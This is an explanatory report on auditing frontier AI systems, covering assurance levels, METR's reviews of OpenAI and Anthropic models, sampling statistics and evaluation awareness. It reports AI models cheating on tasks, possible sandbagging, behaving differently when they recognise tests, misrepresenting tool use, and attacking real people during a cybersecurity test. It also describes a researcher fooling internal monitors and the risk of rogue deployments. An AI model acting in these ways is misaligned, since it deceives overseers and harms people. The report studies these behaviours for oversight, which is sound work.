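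These positions are compatible because auditors need to query a model to support almost any claim about its behaviour, but queries alone cannot support most claims about its limits. The useful question is what else auditors should get. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary customer.

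### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Added access | What auditors can catch | What readers must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Almost everything the company tells them |
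| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Sloppiness; favourable results picked from a larger set; gaps between policy and practice | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditors |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; major decisions as they happen; any employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
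| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing; unannounced inspections of buildings and chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

The scope of an audit widens with the auditor's access. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and the decisions around it, while an AAL-3 auditor may look at anything the company does. At AAL-4, auditors would borrow methods from arms control, such as destroying sample chips to look for tampering and paying rewards to whistleblowers who reveal unrecorded computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need such audits to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

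For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The most advanced could include, for example, any company that within the past year built a system no more than three months behind the best of its time, they suggest. They considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and the two highest levels possibly in 2027 if large investments began soon. They warn that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

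The name "limited assurance" comes from accounting, where it means something partly similar. In both fields, the practitioner relies on the company's statements and reports having found nothing alarming. An example conclusion for AAL-1 is that three weeks of testing produced "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". But an accountant may not switch to limited assurance because evidence is missing, whereas a developer that refuses to show its logs can still have an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that such an engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

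Reasonable assurance has no exact counterpart among the levels. AAL-2 resembles it in that the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. But a financial auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, while an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not committing fraud. Only AAL-3 is comparable on that point, and in January 2026 its own proponents thought it would be very difficult at best to achieve. An investor would therefore be wrong to treat AAL-2's "moderate assurance" as nearly as good as an audit of the accounts.

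The levels are also too loosely defined for two auditors to agree on every case. In a hypothetical ten-week engagement, the auditor queries one model with its safety filters off, reads an unredacted safety case, and interviews the safety and security teams, but sees no training logs. The length fits either of the first two levels. The safety case and interviews fit AAL-2, but the lack of training logs is more consistent with AAL-1. The paper describes access "typical" of each level but gives no rule for classifying an engagement with only some of it.

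Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as an initial vocabulary, so some ambiguity is forgivable, but when parts of an engagement reach different levels, a developer could advertise the higher one. A stricter rule would assign the lowest level that any part of the engagement reaches. Defining the levels by what readers still have to trust would also help, because that column of the table is more precise than the others. For example, two competent people should agree on whether an auditor reran the company's tests or accepted its account of them.

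### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. METR assessed whether GPT-5 or its near successors could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to do so.

A model may score low on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because it is hiding it. To check whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, METR obtained its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, and had an AI system review them. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped determine that this was unlikely. It also found many cases in which the model had cheated on its tasks. An evaluator who saw only final answers could have missed much of this.

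Working notes are good evidence only if they reflect what the model is doing. A developer could have trained its model to write innocent-looking notes, and an outsider couldn't tell this from reading them. METR was uncertain how to interpret its results, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

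The public saw only part of this exchange. Sato, a METR author, later said the published report omitted details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of these omissions affected the conclusions. Readers therefore had to trust OpenAI's answers to METR and METR's judgment that the omissions did not matter.

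Accountants also collect written statements from management but don't treat them as sufficient evidence on their own. The statements are still useful, because a company that has answered a direct question in writing can't later say that nobody asked, and the employee who drafts the answer may have to find out what it is. If a question concerns how OpenAI trained the model, an auditor with a sample of the training logs could check at least part of the answer. Checking answers this way would be the most natural next step from the GPT-5 evaluation.

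Access improved afterwards. When METR (2026) evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final version, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. The railfree version, which has no guardrails, is valuable because it gives an idea of the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post, as they had for GPT-5.

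### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has taken a different approach with Anthropic, which writes reports on the dangers of its models and asks outsiders to criticise the reports. The first report covered sabotage, in which a model working inside or outside the company secretly undermines the people it works for, perhaps by planting a flaw in a safety test. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the argument would also hold for some future models.

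For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so the reviewers could judge whether the public version gave a fair picture. Readers with only the public version could not check this. The reviewers broadly agreed that the risk was very low. Much of the underlying evidence still came from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

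Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. The label fits the amount of trust involved but fits the method less well, since AAL-1 auditors mainly run their own tests on a system, while these reviewers assessed an argument the company had written.

Reviewing an argument can still be demanding. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted copy, summarised the redactions for the public and found the evidence generally clear. It reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report separately and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences. Other auditors should also publish a review of each version, because companies often correct a draft after hearing criticism, and readers who see only a final, favourable review don't learn what the first draft got wrong.

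In a less favourable review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives some of the reasons. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic relied on. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

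Neither criticism required access to the weights or the training data. A good reviewer can find a gap in reasoning from the text alone, but not a fact that the company left out, whether by choice or because nobody there thought it relevant.

Some reviews are based only on a developer's written report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed all of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this at the top, but the public still never learns of the reviews that a company blocks.

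### Evaluators with an employee's access

In 2026 METR also began to collect evidence inside companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026*, AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it.

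The evidence for this conclusion varied a good deal in strength. The strongest came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought. METR therefore concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

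That conclusion depends on models thinking in readable text. Information about the models' architecture supported this assumption, because none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The report combined a direct experiment, technical information and company statements, and a single assurance level for the whole report would hide the differences between these kinds of evidence.

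In October 2026 Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there were six evaluators and that the company could not veto what they published. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the attraction of such an arrangement is that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. The company also concedes that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

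METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used this access to examine how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI development. This matters because a company whose models improve each other quickly may have little time to notice a danger and respond.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

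The evaluators judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

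Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. An outsider could have attempted the first estimate using public test scores, but estimating AI's share of the acceleration required information about staff, computing power and daily work that only the company had.

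Access also let the evaluators compare Anthropic's public and internal statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

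The public sentence was defensible, since a factor of 1.97 is below two, but as METR pointed out, it was less informative than "roughly two". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

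The November assessment looks like an AAL-2 audit in its length, interviews and data, but it covers only one subject, and the data came from Anthropic's own records. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks could notice inconsistencies in those records, but probably could not establish that the records were complete.

The assessment's main weakness is its limited public disclosure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely.

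### Trade secrets, stolen weights and dangerous information

Developers give three main reasons for withholding evidence. Rivals might learn how they train their models, thieves might steal the weights, and criminals might learn how to defeat safeguards or build weapons. Anthropic mentions both malicious use and commercial sensitivity, and gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. All three reasons are legitimate, but no single remedy suits them all.

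The risk to the weights is the easiest to contain, because an auditor can use them without taking a copy. The auditor works on the developer's premises or on a device that the developer monitors, runs tests on the developer's computers and leaves with the results. Brundage and colleagues add that this setup should prevent the developer from watching the tests, because the developer could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

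Secure enclaves might protect both sides. These are sealed areas of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read, so the developer would not see the test questions and the auditor would not see the weights. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, but only on small systems that no customer used. For the largest models, a locked room and a monitored laptop are more realistic for now.

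Dangerous information is harder to handle, because the auditor has to understand it to judge it. A biologist who assesses whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen has to read that advice. The developer can limit how many people read it. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing an audit into compartments, so that the person who reads the biological results never sees the security weaknesses. The public loses little if the report omits the details. Most readers would learn what they need from a statement such as "The model gave correct instructions for nine of twelve steps", which doesn't reveal the steps.

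Trade secrets are hardest to protect when an auditor works for several rival developers. Companies considering a merger have a similar problem and use "clean teams", whose members may see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict. An AI auditor could assign separate teams to competing clients, with contracts that make leaks expensive. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material, and privacy law restricts access to some datasets.

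These measures govern what the auditor may see but do little for readers, and the November assessment shows why. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason, and perhaps even a safety one, since faster progress at every company could increase the danger. But the best evidence that a company has sped up its research is likely to include how it did so. In this case, the confidential information and the evidence were largely the same material, so even careful editing could not have separated them.

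METR handled the redactions about as well as its terms allowed. It had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the missing text. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. This arrangement is a clear improvement on approval by the company's legal team.

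Even so, a list of missing evidence is a poor substitute for the evidence itself when that evidence is ambiguous. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain what to make of it. When a report omits conflicting evidence about, for example, the speed of research, readers can't weigh it for themselves. They lose little by taking the auditor's word if the omitted evidence is conclusive.

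One answer is to have someone else judge the redactions. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would give an oversight body the unredacted report and the power to inspect the audit. A smaller version seems possible now, in which two or three outside experts sign the same confidentiality agreement as the auditor, read the full evidence, and publish a page on whether they would have reached the same conclusion. The contract could also set a date on which each redaction expires unless the developer justifies it again, because a training method that gives a company an advantage may be common knowledge a year later.

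Some developers will refuse to show evidence even under these protections. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle such disputes quickly. If a developer has no adequate reason for refusing, they want the auditor to infer that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable (an adverse inference). They cite financial audit standards, but those standards require a qualified opinion or disclaimer, which is milder because the auditor reports only that the evidence was missing. The milder rule may be the better place to start, because an AI auditor will often be unable to tell whether a developer is hiding a problem or protecting an invention.

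## What testing can and cannot show about an AI system

Even an auditor with complete access can examine only part of what an AI system does. Tolliver's agent decides 480,000 refund requests a year, and its auditor might look at a few dozen or a few hundred. How much the auditor can conclude from a clean result depends on the number of cases examined and on several assumptions about how the system behaves. Most of those assumptions are harder to defend for an AI model than for a payroll process.

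### Four ways to test a control

Auditors test controls through inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Tolliver's employees review refunds above $200. Inquiry means asking them how they do it, which shows whether they understand the rule but not whether they follow it. Observation means sitting beside an employee for an afternoon, though the employee will probably be more careful than usual. Inspection means reading the approval log and the documents behind it. Re-performance means deciding the same case independently, using the same order and policy, and comparing the result with the employee's decision.

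Inspection has the advantage of testing work that has already been done, so people can't react to the test except by forging the record. When an auditor picks a refund from last March, for example, the employee has already either reviewed it or failed to.

Ordinary software usually needs less testing than people do. If a payment program rejects a $201 refund once, it will reject the next one too unless someone changes the program. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so a single test proves little. A new model also has no record of real use to inspect before release, so auditors learn about it mainly by observing how it responds to repeated tests.

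### What a clean sample proves

If a random sample contains no failures, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result.

Suppose the control fails in a proportion p of all cases. The chance that one random case is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor chooses a small probability α, such as 5%, and finds the failure rate at which a clean sample would be exactly that unlikely:

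(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

When a test of n cases finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at confidence 1 − α is 1 − α^(1/n). With 25 cases and an α of 5%, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. The true rate may well be zero, but if it were above 11.3%, fewer than one in 20 samples of 25 cases would contain no failures.

| Clean cases | Upper limit at 90% confidence | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Failures the 95% limit allows in 480,000 cases |
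|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% | 54,200 |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 23,400 |
| 500 | 0.46% | 0.60% | 2,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.0023% | 0.0030% | 14 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00008% | 0.0001% | Fewer than 1 |

For large samples at 95% confidence, the formula reduces to roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who wants to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore needs about three million cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the auditor needs about 4.7 million cases.

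*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to OpenAI's models. A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in each sample of about 100,000.

### Access approvals and rare disasters

A limit of 11.3% is often low enough for access approvals. If Tolliver grants access 300 times a year, up to 34 of those grants could lack approval at that limit. Most of those people probably needed the access, and a regular review of access rights would catch many of the others. Broken approval processes also tend to fail often, because a manager who neglects approvals skips many of them. If one grant in ten lacks approval, a sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one.

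Dangerous model behaviour can matter even when it is very rare. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in 100,000 conversations, and people have 10 million conversations with it a day. It would give such instructions about 100 times a day, and a later review could not take them back. An auditor who reads 2,500 random conversations would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one case.

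A program can send three million short questions to a model fairly cheaply, but judging the answers by hand, at five minutes each, would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working for a year. Developers therefore use another model as the grader, and it will miss some failures. If the grader catches only a share s of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes (1 − α^(1/n)) / s, so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the limit.

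Testers can find failures faster with prompts designed to provoke them, but the failure rate on those prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed output changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between OpenAI models. OpenAI's set of challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in only seven, about the number expected by chance.

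### Whether the test cases resemble real ones

The formula assumes that the auditor draws cases at random from the ones that matter. An auditor can do this with last year's access approvals because a complete list of them exists, but someone testing a model that nobody has used yet has to guess what people will ask it.

Williams and colleagues reduce the guesswork by starting from real conversations with the previous model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour in these replies. The method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, and its forecasts of actual rates were generally within a factor of two to five.

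Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The method forecast that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, 21 times as high. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method did no better than guessing that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. But it did beat that guess in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which is where a forecast is most useful.

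An outside auditor usually can't obtain a developer's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the predictions were within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, because WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. The public data could help an auditor assess a general chatbot but would be of little use for Tolliver's refund agent.

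Neither dataset accounts for people who choose their words to make the system fail. A fraudster who finds a phrase that works will send it repeatedly, even if it was rare in last year's messages.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose Tolliver's 500 test requests consist of 20 stories with 25 variations on each. If the agent treats every variation of a story alike, the auditor has in effect tested only 20 cases, and the 95% limit is 13.9% instead of 0.6%. If the results are only partly alike, a rough correction is to divide the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per story and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With a ρ of 0.2, the 500 requests count as about 86 independent ones, and the limit is 3.4%.

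### How quickly an audit ages

A test result describes the version that the auditor tested. METR (2026) recorded its observations about the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, after testing an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When customers could first use the model, the outside evidence was nearly seven weeks old and came from an earlier version.

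Annual reports age much more than this. Suppose Tolliver's report for 2026 reaches its customers in March 2027, and they rely on it until the next one arrives a year later. By then, some of the evidence will be more than two years old. If Tolliver changes its prompt or model every three weeks, the agent will have gone through about 20 versions since the audited period ended.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but those updates would also make an old test result out of date.

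Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met. Tolliver's auditor could, for example, limit a finding on accuracy to one version of the prompt and one of the model. New releases and serious incidents would trigger further reviews. This approach seems better than a fixed expiry date, because a certificate can stop being reliable months before it expires.

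More frequent tests also help by catching harmful changes sooner. If a harmful change is equally likely at any time, an annual test comes six months after it on average, and a quarterly test like AIUC-1's comes after six or seven weeks. When Tolliver's supplier released its bad update on 1 March, a test at the end of that month could have limited the extra mistakes to 1,600 instead of 4,800.

However, the test would have to be large enough. A sample of 25 decisions would contain 1.5 mistakes on average at the old error rate of 6% and 2.5 at the new rate of 10%, a difference too small to detect reliably. A sample of 400 would contain about 24 mistakes at the old rate and 40 at the new rate, which is a clear warning.

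Continuous testing would find the problem even sooner, but it would also produce more false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce about 18 false alarms a year, and staff who have investigated a dozen of them may ignore a real one. Testing more often also does not fix a test that omits important cases or that the model distinguishes from ordinary use.

### Models that recognise tests

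AI researchers call a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it "evaluation awareness". An auditor needs to know how often a model recognises a test and how much this changes its behaviour. Developers have measured the frequency much better than the effect on behaviour.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it to decide whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. When the researchers built tests from real conversations, the model classified only 5.12% of them as tests, so realistic inputs remove most of these clues.

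This experiment measured whether a model could spot a test when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked at whether models raise the possibility unprompted. In one of its tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. The figure comes from a single test, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would with a customer.

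Anthropic's own measurement comes closer to showing how treating a situation as a test affects a model's behaviour. An investigator used interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into readable form, to review transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

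These figures come from Anthropic's description of the model, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That criticism is fair, since the model could have been more careful in those transcripts because it expected to be judged, or more reckless because it thought nobody could get hurt.

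Other experiments have found effects in both directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative study, done in a couple of days, in which models faced an artificial task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence at the start of the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An auditor who tested only with the sentence included would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five.

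Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. So an auditor can't correct for a model's recognition of a test by adding a standard margin to the measured failure rate.

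This ambiguity can also make an improvement hard to explain. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Repeating the test would probably not settle the disagreement.

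Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An auditor should do the same and report the failure as an exception, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

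### The effect on an audit opinion

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests of a model and finds no failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.3% at 95% confidence. But suppose that in 96% of the runs, the model wrote about whether it was being tested. The remaining 40 runs support a limit of 7.2%. Even that may be too low, because the model may have recognised some of those 40 tests without writing about it.

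The auditor can still report that the model passed 1,000 runs of a test that the report describes. But without evidence that the model behaves the same way in use, the auditor can't give reasonable assurance that its failure rate with customers is below 0.3%. If the developer's claim is about customers, the auditor should qualify the opinion, or disclaim an opinion if the claim rests mainly on these tests. The auditor should not switch to limited assurance instead.

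The developer could narrow its claim to behaviour under test conditions and receive a clean opinion on that narrower claim. This would be honest, but readers would probably take the opinion to mean more than it does. The audit report should at least state how often the model recognised the tests and how the auditor allowed for it.

Controls that don't depend on the model's choices work the same way whether or not the agent suspects a test. Tolliver's payment software rejects any unapproved $201 refund, so an auditor can give much firmer assurance about the payment limit than about the agent's judgment. A company that wants a strong audit opinion on a powerful agent has a reason to rely more on such limits.

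### Looking inside the model

White-box examination may reveal that a model recognises a test even when it never says so. Researchers can also suppress the internal signs of recognition and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. When the company suppressed features connected with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that some of its good behaviour had depended on noticing the test.

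An auditor could report both results as a range. If a model fails 1% of tests normally and 5% when its recognition of the test is suppressed, the higher figure is a reason to doubt the lower one. But 5% isn't necessarily the failure rate in use, because suppressing part of a model may also affect other things. Auditors with different tools might also disagree about what counts as a sign of recognition, so white-box results do not yet meet the standard of consistent measurement very well. For now, they are more useful for questioning a clean test result than for confirming one.

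### Watching real use

Records of real use are the closest equivalent to inspecting last year's approvals, because the model was doing actual work when it made them. An auditor can also search all of the records instead of taking a sample. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of this kind through Anthropic's own test and training records for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic.

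Random sampling would have been nearly useless for finding the four incidents. If each occupied one transcript, a sample of three million transcripts would have had about a 2.5% chance of including any of them.

But a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of relevant records that included the fourth incident. The larger search found all four known incidents again, but by the zero-failure formula, four successes out of four show only that the search misses fewer than 53% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. An auditor could test the search better by planting several hundred realistic incidents in the records and counting how many it finds.

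Monitoring has gaps too. Williams and colleagues' figures on real use of OpenAI's models leave out enterprise customers and companies that access the models through their own software, so they would not include a business like Tolliver. Monitoring also begins after release, so a severe failure may do its damage before monitoring detects it.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. An auditor who relies on a monitor therefore has to test it again for each new model, even if the monitor has not changed.

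Incidents from real use can improve the next round of tests. After several incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures it had observed. Better results on those tests then led to safer behaviour in use. This is good evidence that the tests measured how the model behaves in real use, though only for kinds of failure that had already happened.

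### Safety cases as audit evidence

No single kind of evidence is enough, so someone has to explain how the different kinds fit together. A safety case can do this if it states the assumptions behind each of its claims.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument of this kind about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that various kinds of harm are likely to be mitigated. The report also lists four limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

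An auditor can trace what would follow if that were true. The claim that Anthropic's assessment would have revealed a severe, pervasive problem would weaken, because the assessment depends on tests. The claims about mitigation might still hold, since restrictions on what a model can reach don't depend on its good behaviour. The auditor should also check whether arguments presented as separate rely on the same evidence. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as separate support, but if much of that experience came from similar tests, both arguments could fail together.

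The wording of the report's claims is a weakness, because two competent reviewers could attach quite different numbers to "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Uncertainty also compounds across claims. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to hold and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only 59% likely. An auditor could reasonably confirm that the evidence for each claim exists and supports it, but should be much more hesitant to give an opinion that the overall risk is "low".

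Safety cases are easier to revise than certificates. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. An auditor can check whether a company makes such changes promptly and whether it specified in advance which events would require them.

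Tolliver's safety case could be much shorter. It might rely on the payment limit, the 97% accuracy target and a claim that staff will repeat the accuracy tests after any change to the prompt or model. The auditor could check that last claim by comparing the dates of changes and tests. After a model change, the payment limit would still apply, but the accuracy claim would not be valid until Tolliver had new test results.

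## Who the auditors are, who pays them and who checks them

Tolliver's auditor could have suitable criteria, complete access and well-designed tests, and still overlook a problem because Tolliver pays the fee and wants a clean opinion. Readers of an audit report therefore also need to know about the auditor's independence, competence and quality supervision. An independent auditor has no interest or relationship likely to bias the conclusion, and a competent one can understand the subject and judge the evidence. Quality supervision means that someone else inspects the auditor's work and can act if it is bad.

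An auditor can have independence, expertise or outside review without having the other two. A firm with no ties to the company it audits may know nothing about language models, and an engineer who understands them well may own shares in that company. Even an independent expert may get careless if nobody reviews their work.

### Accountants, certification bodies and research evaluators

| | Accounting firm | Accredited certification body | Research evaluator |
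|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays | The audited company | The audited company | Donors or a government |
| Independence | A professional code on fees, investments and other services | Impartiality rules, including a ban on advising clients about the systems it certifies | Its own policies and whatever terms it negotiates |
| Competence | State licences and professional standards | Assessment by an accreditation body | Reputation and published research |
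| Supervision | Peer review and state boards | The accreditation body | Readers and critics |

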